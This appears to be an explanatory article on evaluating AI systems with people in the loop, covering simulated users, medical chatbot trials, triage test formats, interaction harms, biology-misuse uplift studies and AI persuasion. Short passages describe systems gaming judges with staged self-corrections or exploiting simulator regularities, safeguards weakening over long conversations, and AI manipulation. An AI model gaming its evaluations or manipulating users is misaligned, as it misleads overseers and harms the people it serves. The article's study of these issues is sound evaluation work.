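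In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for anyone who wants to use one to assess an application. The pilot's results suggest that evaluators should decide how to summarize the data before seeing it, because the choice between a mean and a median changed which test determined a result.

### Judging a whole trajectory

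Xuan and colleagues define an evaluation as a procedure *E* that takes evidence from a set *X* and returns a judgement from a set *Y*:

*E*: *X* → *Y*

When the evidence is a single answer, *E* can compare it with a correct answer or a policy. In an interactive evaluation, the evidence is a trajectory, which includes what the system saw and did at each step, how the user or software responded, and the final state of everything involved. The evaluator must decide which parts of this record count and how much.

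Xuan and colleagues count several messages in a row as interaction only if earlier outputs affect later inputs in a way that matters for the judgement. ARIA's prewritten "Ok, thanks" doesn't meet this condition, because it is sent whether the previous recipe was good or terrible. A single search can meet it if the result changes what the system can do next.

The probability of a trajectory with *T* exchanges makes clear what the evaluator has to supply:

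P(*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ | *c*), up to *t* = *T*, = ∏ₜ P(*x*ₜ | earlier exchanges, *c*) × P(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ, earlier exchanges, *c*)

The factor for *y*ₜ describes the system under test, and the factor for *x*ₜ describes the person or thing it interacts with. Every test therefore needs a way to choose *x*ₜ. A script fixes each *x*ₜ in advance, a red teamer chooses it to make the system fail, and a field tester chooses it to complete an ordinary task, such as getting dinner. This is why the three columns of ARIA scores can differ even though the application is the same.

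Two runs can end in the same state and still deserve different verdicts. Suppose the recipe app asks one cook about allergies and then orders a safe meal. With another cook, it orders cashew sauce and cancels the order when she objects. Both cooks get a nut-free dinner, so a test that scored only the final state would rate the two runs equally, even though the second dinner was safe only because the cook caught the mistake.

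Xuan and colleagues find that many existing tests record trajectories but then reduce them to whether the task succeeded, and that comparatively few measure whether a system can recover from a mistake. They recommend reporting the outcome, the process and the risk separately. To test recovery, an evaluator can introduce a problem on purpose. For instance, the cook could mention her allergy only after the app has filled the basket, and the app would pass if it took the sauce out.

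One objection is that only success can be measured clearly, while any score for the process depends on someone's opinion about how a task should be done. Xuan and colleagues accept that process scores involve choices, but reply that a success score does too, because it treats all successful routes as equally good. This reply is fair when the route affects someone's safety. Otherwise, the success score is better because it takes less work, and Xuan and colleagues agree that an interactive test is unnecessary if a fixed prompt and a final answer contain all the relevant evidence.

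Systems may also learn to produce trajectories that get high scores from the judge by including long plans and staged self-corrections. The best protection is to score things a program can check, such as whether the sauce is still in the basket.

Small details of the set-up can also change a result. If nobody clears the app's memory between sessions, the app may avoid nuts for one tester because an earlier tester mentioned an allergy. ARIA's field testers stopped when they were satisfied, so a tester who believed a wrong answer would have stopped before the app could correct it. Xuan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish the stopping and reset rules, along with the system's tools, memory and permitted number of retries. Without these details, two teams can run different tests and believe they were the same.

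### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow, so many evaluators use a language model to play the user. The simulated user follows a description, such as "you are planning dinner for four and cannot eat nuts, but mention it only if asked", and writes each message after reading the system's last reply, which makes the test interactive in the sense above. Simulation also lets a developer run thousands of conversations overnight, restart them all from the same point, and represent people whom it would be wrong to put at risk. Xuan and colleagues list several tests built this way, including τ-bench, in which an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated user.

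A simulated user may not behave enough like a real one, and small differences can add up over a conversation. Suppose a simulator responds as a real user would 95% of the time, and a single mismatch sends the conversation off course. After ten simulated user turns, only about 60% of the conversations would still be on course (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Running more simulated conversations reduces the random error in a result, but if the simulator is more patient or more articulate than real people, every conversation will have that bias. In a medical trial described in the next section, simulated patients did not predict the difficulties that real people had.

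A biased simulator can rank two versions of a product in the wrong order. In an invented example, a recipe app gives unsafe suggestions to 2% of allergic users, and the company tests two ways to fix it. Version A asks about allergies at the start and is always safe if the user answers. Version B asks nothing but checks the basket, which catches three quarters of the unsafe suggestions. The simulated users always answer, so Version A looks safer in the simulation. Only 60% of real users answer, so Version A would still give unsafe suggestions to 0.8% of allergic users, compared with 0.5% for Version B.

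| Version of the app (all numbers invented) | Unsafe with simulated users | Unsafe with real users |
|---|---|---|
| A: asks about allergies | 0% | 0.8% |
| B: checks the basket | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A does better in the simulator, but B is safer for the people who will use the app. If the company also trains the app against the simulator, the problem can get worse, because training rewards whatever works on users who always answer. Xuan and colleagues warn more generally that a system may exploit regularities in a simulated user or judge without gaining the ability the test was meant to measure, much as a model can memorise the answers to a fixed test.

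Xuan and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds when a different simulator or judge is used. In the example, a simulator that sometimes ignored questions would have exposed the problem. But several simulators can share a fault, particularly if they run on similar models, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Xuan and colleagues also think that claims about what users intend or find appropriate often need human validation. Even a modest number of real conversations would have shown that four users in ten skip the question. Simulated users are probably most useful for finding failures, since a developer can read the transcript and judge whether a real person might have done the same. To estimate how often those failures will happen to customers, the developer needs to know how customers behave.

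### What field tests can't reach

Real people are a better guide to ordinary use, but a field test rarely has enough of them to detect uncommon harms. If none of 19 testers encountered a particular failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 15% of users, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 testers with no failures, assuming they resemble the product's eventual users. Recruiting people with allergies would help to find a dangerous recipe sooner, but the result would apply only to them.

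Interactive tests are expensive because they require repeated runs in environments that keep track of changes, as well as stored trajectories and people or programs to judge them. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that making such tests the default could favour large laboratories over independent evaluators. They add that some of the expense is avoidable, because many existing tests already produce logs and other intermediate records that evaluators throw away.

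Fixed prompts are still better for some purposes. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that NIST, in its draft guidance, considers automated tests most suitable for structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and less suitable when people are part of what is being evaluated. A field test is also harder to repeat exactly, because returning testers have learned how the system behaves and new testers are different people. A change in score between versions may therefore be due to the testers.

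The greatest limit is ethical, because to find out in a field test whether an unsafe recipe injures people, the evaluator would have to let somebody with an allergy eat it. In ARIA, field testers only had a conversation and then answered a questionnaire, which asked how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal. The published score excluded their answers to that question and their answers about whether they trusted the application. The scores therefore describe conversations and people's opinions of them. They contain no evidence about what anyone did afterwards, which is part of the severity term, S, in the expression for expected harm.

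NIST used stand-ins for more serious dangers. Red teamers tried to extract television spoilers, which stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. Unsuitable recipes stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and false travel advice stood in for any confident falsehood. Because a leaked spoiler harms nobody, NIST can let ordinary people attack the chatbot freely and publish how they did it.

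A stand-in for dangerous information is useful only if systems and people treat it like the real thing, which is doubtful. Developers have little reason to protect the ending of a television series with the training and classifiers they use against requests about weapons, so an application could leak spoilers easily and still guard dangerous information well. The attackers differ too, because a volunteer with an hour to spare will give up sooner than someone with a serious criminal aim. The spoiler test can show how people try to extract a secret and whether evaluators can recognise a leak, but evaluators can't assume that its success rate applies to weapons.

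Slow changes, such as when a cook gradually stops typing "no peanuts", are also hard to test because a single session ends long before they appear. Researchers can follow people for longer or study a product after release, when users already face the risks and the evaluator doesn't have to create them. But evidence gathered after release comes too late to protect the first people harmed. It may also be scarce. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, NIST found in 2026 that research on feedback loops between people and deployed AI systems was still limited.

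## What changes when ordinary users take part in the test?

Medical advice is a good subject for comparing a model-only test with one that includes people, because many people ask chatbots for it and doctors can agree on the right answers beforehand. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models advise patients, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

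### A trial with 1,298 people

The main evidence is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. The illnesses included a common cold, gallstones and a bleed around the brain. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed which of five options was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each scenario suggested.

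The participants were 1,298 adults in the UK, who each worked through up to two scenarios as if they had the symptoms themselves. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants chose one of the five actions and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses.

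They also ran a model-only test, in which they gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked the same two questions.

| | Models alone (average) | People using a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% with each model | 47% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% with each model | No significant difference from people using a model |

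(The control group's 47% comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.)

The first two columns show how far a model-only test can mislead. A reader who saw only the 94.9% figure would expect people using a chatbot to work out what might be wrong with them nearly every time, but they did so about a third of the time.

The last two columns measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Uplift was negative for naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people using models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). There was no detectable difference between the control group and the people using models in choosing what to do. All four groups did better than the 20% expected from random guessing, but most people in each group chose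 the wrong action, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### Where the information got lost

To find the cause of the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5%, Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for every condition the models had mentioned. Their search divides the drop into two stages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
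| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the first row and the second, where the model had to rely on what participants told it. It fell by at least another 34 points between the second row and the third, where participants had to use the model's replies. The second drop is a net figure, since participants could also name a condition the model never mentioned.

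The loss from user to model came partly from missing symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant left out where the pain was, and Command R+ missed the gallstones.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to go to hospital urgently and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

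The loss from model to user is harder to blame on either side. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. This isn't surprising, because someone who could tell which of two diagnoses was right would have had little need for the chatbot. Two participants seem to have judged the advice by how it sounded, and one said the AI "seemed pretty confident".

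Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This is fair for naming conditions but less so for choosing a course of action, which the models got wrong in nearly 44% of cases when tested without users.

### What the cheaper tests had predicted

A developer would normally look at exam results before paying for a trial with people. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the approximate pass mark of 60%. But in several cases a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded in the matching scenario.

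The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use lay language and not to invent symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. The models chose the right action 56.3% of the time when tested alone, so adding a simulated conversation barely changed that result.

The simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. If they scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only about two or three points higher on choosing the right action, and no higher on naming a condition. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one, so repeating the simulation often added little information.

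One likely reason is that a language model given the scenario reports the symptoms too efficiently. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) found a similar pattern in an unrelated task, where people described a layout bit by bit while most of the language models in the same role described all of it in their first message.

### Old models, imagined symptoms and a search engine

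The most obvious objection to the trial is its age. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. The researchers acknowledge that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

The trial's figures suggest that more medical knowledge would do little to help users name their conditions, because the old models already scored 94.9% alone and could gain at most about five points. The other 60 points were lost in conversation, and a newer model could recover them only by asking better questions or explaining its answers more clearly. The old models had much more room to improve at choosing a course of action, so a model with better judgement might help people there even if the conversations went no more smoothly.

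Nobody in the trial was ill, so a participant who was asked where it hurt had to look back at the text, whereas a patient would just know. Real patients also have more reason to make an effort than someone earning £2.25, though they may be frightened or in pain. These differences could have made the participants' scores too low or too high. They matter most when comparing participants with models working alone, and less when comparing them with the control group, whose members were also imagining their symptoms.

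The control group could search the web, which has also drawn the complaint that the trial doesn't compare a chatbot with no help. But most people who don't ask a chatbot will look online, so a developer who wants to know whether its product improves on what people already have needs this comparison. The control group does limit what the trial can show. In a summary on an Oxford website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. But no group in the trial relied only on its own judgement, and the people who used models did about as well as everybody else at deciding what to do.

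Finally, the researchers recorded what participants said they would do, which may not predict whether someone with real chest pain goes to hospital. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that research on how people respond to medical chatbots also relies largely on stated intentions.

### What newer models do with a vague complaint

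Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, studied the first of the two losses with models from 2026. They wrote four cases in which the patient starts with a short, harmless-sounding message and gives the serious facts later. In one, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and only later mentions taking insulin for diabetes, skipping a dose and breathing strangely. Together, these suggest a dangerous complication called ketoacidosis.

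They sent these scripts to models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included advice on self-care before the patient had answered any questions. For the vomiting patient, all three models gave home-care advice straight away, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. The models often asked questions in the same message as the advice, but a patient who felt ill might stop reading before reaching them.

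The researchers then added a general instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, correct any dangerous plan, recommend the right level of care and give the patient a summary to read to a clinician. Early self-care advice fell from 9 of 12 cases to none, and the number of conversations containing a summary rose from none to 10 of 12. So a developer could fix part of the problem by changing how the product is set up, without retraining the model. Even with the instruction, though, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply.

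This was a small demonstration with four hand-picked cases, each run only once per model and condition. Still, it fits with *MedRoundsQA* (2026), where resident doctors and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the doctors needed 40% fewer turns. Doctors spend years learning to take a history, a skill that helps them diagnose patients. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the history alone led to the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

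The inconsistency that Bean and colleagues saw also persists. According to *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), even strong models change their advice on how urgently to seek care when the wording of a message changes in medically unimportant ways.

### When the answer format changes the verdict

A dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows most clearly why it is risky to read too much into any of these scores. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that the product *under-triaged* 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended care that was not urgent enough.

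Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test looked more like an exam than a consultation, because the model had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. The 51.6% also came from only four cases, each in 16 variants. The researchers did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave six other models the basic version of the test's 60 cases, varying how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer.

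| How the patient wrote | How the model answered | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Ordinary patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Ordinary patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

When the models answered in their own words, every apparent failure in an emergency was advice to get care the same day. The grading scale had no such option, so the graders put this advice under "within 24–48 hours", which made the free-form answers seem much more dangerous. Waiting until later in the day could matter in an asthma attack, but same-day advice is still a much smaller mistake than telling someone to wait until the day after tomorrow.

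In addition, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report, such as a new symptom. A test with a single message cannot show whether the patient would have checked, or what the model would have said next. The format had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment by the same team. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

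Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test human users either, so their results neither confirm nor refute the Oxford trial. They suggest that the trial's 56.3% figure for models alone might have been different with another answer format, since those models also had to choose from fixed options. The answer format is less of a problem for the drop from models to people, because the participants chose from the same five options.

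A closer comparison may come from a completed trial in China, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. According to its registry entry, members of the public used either a language model or an ordinary search engine to diagnose common illnesses. A copy of the entry on Syfrah names the model as DeepSeek. Because participants also had to make a first guess without help, the design could separate people's own judgement from what they find online, two things that the Oxford control group mixed together.

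### Harms that take time

A bad answer about chest pain can cause harm in a single conversation. Other harms develop over many conversations, even though no single answer looks wrong. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) define these *interaction harms* as changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that build up through repeated use. Their main examples are relying too heavily on a system for one's thinking, being manipulated by it and becoming unhealthily attached to it. They imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass an ordinary safety test, but the student gradually comes to depend on the companion and lets it shape his decisions.

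They find three faults in the usual tests. One is that the tests are static, meaning they score single replies. A slightly biased comment about a job applicant may make little difference by itself, but a manager who reads such comments every day may start hiring differently. Some behaviour also appears only later in a conversation. In one study they cite, models sometimes began to express human-like desires only after several turns.

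The tests are also designed as if all users were the same. The prompts usually come from researchers or paid online workers, but people differ in what they know, how they write and what state they are in, and models respond to these differences. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user seems to be, and that they produce more toxic replies to African American English than to Standard American English.

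The remaining fault is that the tests don't measure how a text affects people. A grader can tell whether a text is illegal or abusive by reading it, but not whether it manipulates people, because that depends on whether it changes anyone's mind. To find out, researchers have to measure the people who use the system, for example with an established questionnaire for loneliness or regret, or by recording whether they follow the system's suggestion to donate money or reveal personal details.

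This argument is convincing about what static tests miss, but it doesn't establish how common the harms are. A daily companion might leave many people better off. Fixed prompts also remain useful. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once an experiment with people has shown that a way of talking causes harm, developers can check for it with an inexpensive static test. If flattery turned out to make users dependent, a developer could count how often each new model flatters. The check would be reliable only as long as flattery kept having the same effect, so someone would need to repeat the experiment from time to time.

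### Why long-term evidence is difficult to read

Conversation logs are one source of evidence about long-term use. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a project that studied users' emotional well-being by analyzing millions of ChatGPT conversations and surveying some of the users over time. Logs show what people actually do, and there are enough of them to reveal rare events, but they can't easily show what caused what.

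Suppose a companion app has 1,000 users, 200 of whom were lonely before they started. Half of the lonely people and one in eight of the others become heavy users. The app then has 200 heavy users, 100 of whom are lonely, and 800 light users, 100 of whom are also lonely. Loneliness is four times as common among the heavy users (50% against 12.5%), although the app has not made anyone lonelier.

Researchers running a randomised trial avoid this problem by assigning the app at random. But participants still choose how much they use it, unless the researchers fix that too. So if a trial reports that the participants who chatted most ended up loneliest, that finding has the same weakness as the logs. The comparison between the groups the researchers assigned is more reliable.

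Null results need similar care. Imagine that 500 people get the companion and 500 don't, and that it makes five users lonelier by three points on a ten-point scale but doesn't affect the rest. The group's average loneliness rises by 0.03 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.13, so the trial would almost certainly find no effect. That result would be good evidence against widespread harm, but almost no evidence on whether the companion harms a few users.

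Recruiting the people most at risk would expose them to the harm researchers want to study. Ibrahim and colleagues think simulated users may be the better choice for some questions, such as how young people become attached to an AI. The Oxford trial gives some reason to doubt this, because if a simulated patient can't reproduce how a person describes a stomach ache, it is unlikely to reproduce how a lonely teenager changes over six months.

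### Long conversations

A longer conversation can be less safe because it gives the model more chances to break a rule and because the model's safeguards may weaken as it goes on. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others. A conversation with ten replies then has about a 1% chance of containing a violation, and one with 200 replies has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), although the model behaves no worse at the end than at the beginning. If its safeguards also weaken, so that the rate is 0.3% for the last hundred replies, the chance rises to about 33%.

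A tester who counts only the conversations that went wrong cannot tell whether a safeguard weakened as the conversation went on or the model had the same small chance of failing at every turn. A weakening safeguard needs repair, whereas a constant error rate can only be lowered at every turn. Testers therefore need to report how often a model fails at each point in a conversation.

There is some evidence that models perform worse as a conversation goes on. *MedRoundsQA* reports lower accuracy when models have to work through a case over several turns than when they get it all at once. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the model first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. But these are mistakes in diagnosis, and a model could get worse at diagnosis over a long conversation without becoming more willing to help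 with something harmful.

Longer conversations can also help. Some participants in the Oxford trial mentioned important symptoms only after several messages, and some noticed the model's mistakes and corrected them. A developer who cut every conversation short to protect the safeguards would lose these corrections.

### The same answer for different people

OpenAI's model told the vomiting patient in Hua and colleagues' study that food poisoning was possible and suggested toast, rice, bananas and applesauce. This is sensible advice for most people who send that message, but it could delay urgent treatment for someone with diabetes who has skipped their insulin. Graders who see only the message and the reply would probably pass the advice, though they should not if they are also told about the insulin.

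The violation rate described earlier scores each reply with a function V(*x*, *y*) of the prompt and the reply. To include the person's circumstances, *u*, the function would have to become V(*x*, *y*, *u*), and the tester would have to decide how common each set of circumstances is. If 10 in every 1,000 people who send the vomiting message have skipped their insulin, a reply that is unsafe for those 10 but fine for the other 990 is still 99% safe on average.

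The system has no information about the insulin either. Similarly, a model asked to write an urgent-sounding office email can't determine whether the sender is a criminal. A criminal has good reason to hide the missing context, but a patient will usually provide it if asked. One question about regular medication takes the 990 a few seconds to answer and could get the ten to hospital.

Asking won't help if the people around the patient have already persuaded them that nothing is wrong. Hua and colleagues report that in borderline cases in the ChatGPT Health test, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The confidence interval was wide (3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

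Graders who know the circumstances can still disagree about what is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to review 15 answers whose ratings were in dispute. The doctor agreed in all 15 cases with at least one of the two automatic graders about what the model had literally recommended. But the doctor's own view of the right advice fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 cases.

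## Does testing with people make misuse look more or less dangerous?

In the medical trial, people using a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot did alone. That was bad for people who wanted its help, but the same loss would make a user who wants to hurt someone less dangerous. A test of misuse therefore has to measure uplift, the gain that having the system gives a user.

Researchers report uplift in several ways. Let *p*₀ be the chance that someone succeeds at a task without the AI system, and *p*₁ the chance that they succeed with it. Then:

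Difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

Odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% are both threefold, but the first is 2 percentage points and the second is 60. Their odds ratios are about 3 and 21, respectively.

The result also depends on what people can use in the "without" condition. Anthropic favours a comparison with the internet, but the internet now includes AI. If each new model raised the success rate by half, and researchers always compared it with the previous model, they would report only a 1.5-fold increase each time. After three models, the rate would be about 3.4 times what it was at the start (1.5³). In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

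OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. But this score doesn't measure how much o3 would help a novice, because whoever wrote the questions had already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice has to do that herself, judge whether the reply is right, and then carry out the work by hand.

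### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do all this in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used doesn't cause disease.

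All participants had four hours of training in using language models and were then randomly split into two groups of about equal size. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

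The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favoured the group with AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

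The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn laboratory technique better from a demonstration than from text. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

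### What the interval leaves open

There were only nine successes in all, so the main comparison had little chance of detecting a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rate they saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2.

A hypothetical example shows how a study could miss even a large effect. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of getting correct instructions from 30% to 90%, but only one novice in ten can carry them out. Success then rises from 3% to 9%. AI still triples the success rate, but in groups of this size that means about two successes without AI and seven with it, a difference that would not be statistically significant.

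After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The estimated uplift on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. These estimates deserve less weight than the outcome the team had registered in advance, because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

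If 20 in 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with AI, but the interval is wide, from 15 to 52. "No significant difference" is accurate, but the result is consistent with AI slightly hindering novices or more than doubling the number who succeed.

The result also reflects the models available in mid-2025. GPT-5 was released about two weeks before the trial ended, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The researchers supplied the laboratory and set the tasks separately, so even the nine people who succeeded did not show they could run such a project on their own.

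### When the test ends with a written answer

Tests on a computer produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology questions and coding tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.5 times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, not the ratio of the two rates.

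Developers have also relied mainly on written work. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to *Claude 4*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, the internet-only group scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift.

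| Test | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three central laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Written plan, Claude Opus 4 (*Claude 4*) | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |
| All computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | About 5% | Over 17% | About 3.5 |
| Virology troubleshooting questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |

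The models in all these tests were of roughly the same generation, so better models can't explain the higher ratios in the lower rows. A more likely reason is that a language model can produce a written answer for a person to copy, but somebody still has to keep a cell culture alive by hand. Zhang and colleagues think many of the written answers contained text taken directly from a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift in laboratory work "real uplift", to distinguish it from uplift in knowledge.

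A model can help people write a better protocol without helping them write one that works. In a trial for the Mythos Preview system card, PhD biologists wrote a protocol for a demanding virology task, and graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Opus 4.6. Although that is an improvement, neither a protocol with four critical failures nor one with seven would work. Anthropic adds that even if the protocol were perfect, there would still be a large gap between writing it and carrying it out.

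A written test can also understate what people can do, because nobody tries out the plan and its author cannot learn from a failed attempt. The novices in the laboratory, by contrast, could try again for weeks.

People also failed to get the models' full performance on computer-based tasks. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while models working alone scored 49.2%. Still, the models made the novices much better at the test. The novices' result looks reassuring when compared only with the models' score, but alarming when compared only with that of unaided people. The comparison with unaided people matters more for misuse because it shows what the models add.

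The unaided person's resources can settle the result. On one long virology task, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the part where a model would have helped most. (They had also left out part of the instructions by accident, so this is weak evidence.)

### Persuasion

In persuasion, the change in the person is the outcome, so a test without people cannot measure it.

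*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

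The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, each spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Most of the debaters came back for coaching, which included practice against the AI, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

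In the fourth experiment, professional canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 encouraged people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well. But that is a correlation, and the restriction changed length and speed together, so the results don't prove that the claims caused the AI's advantage.

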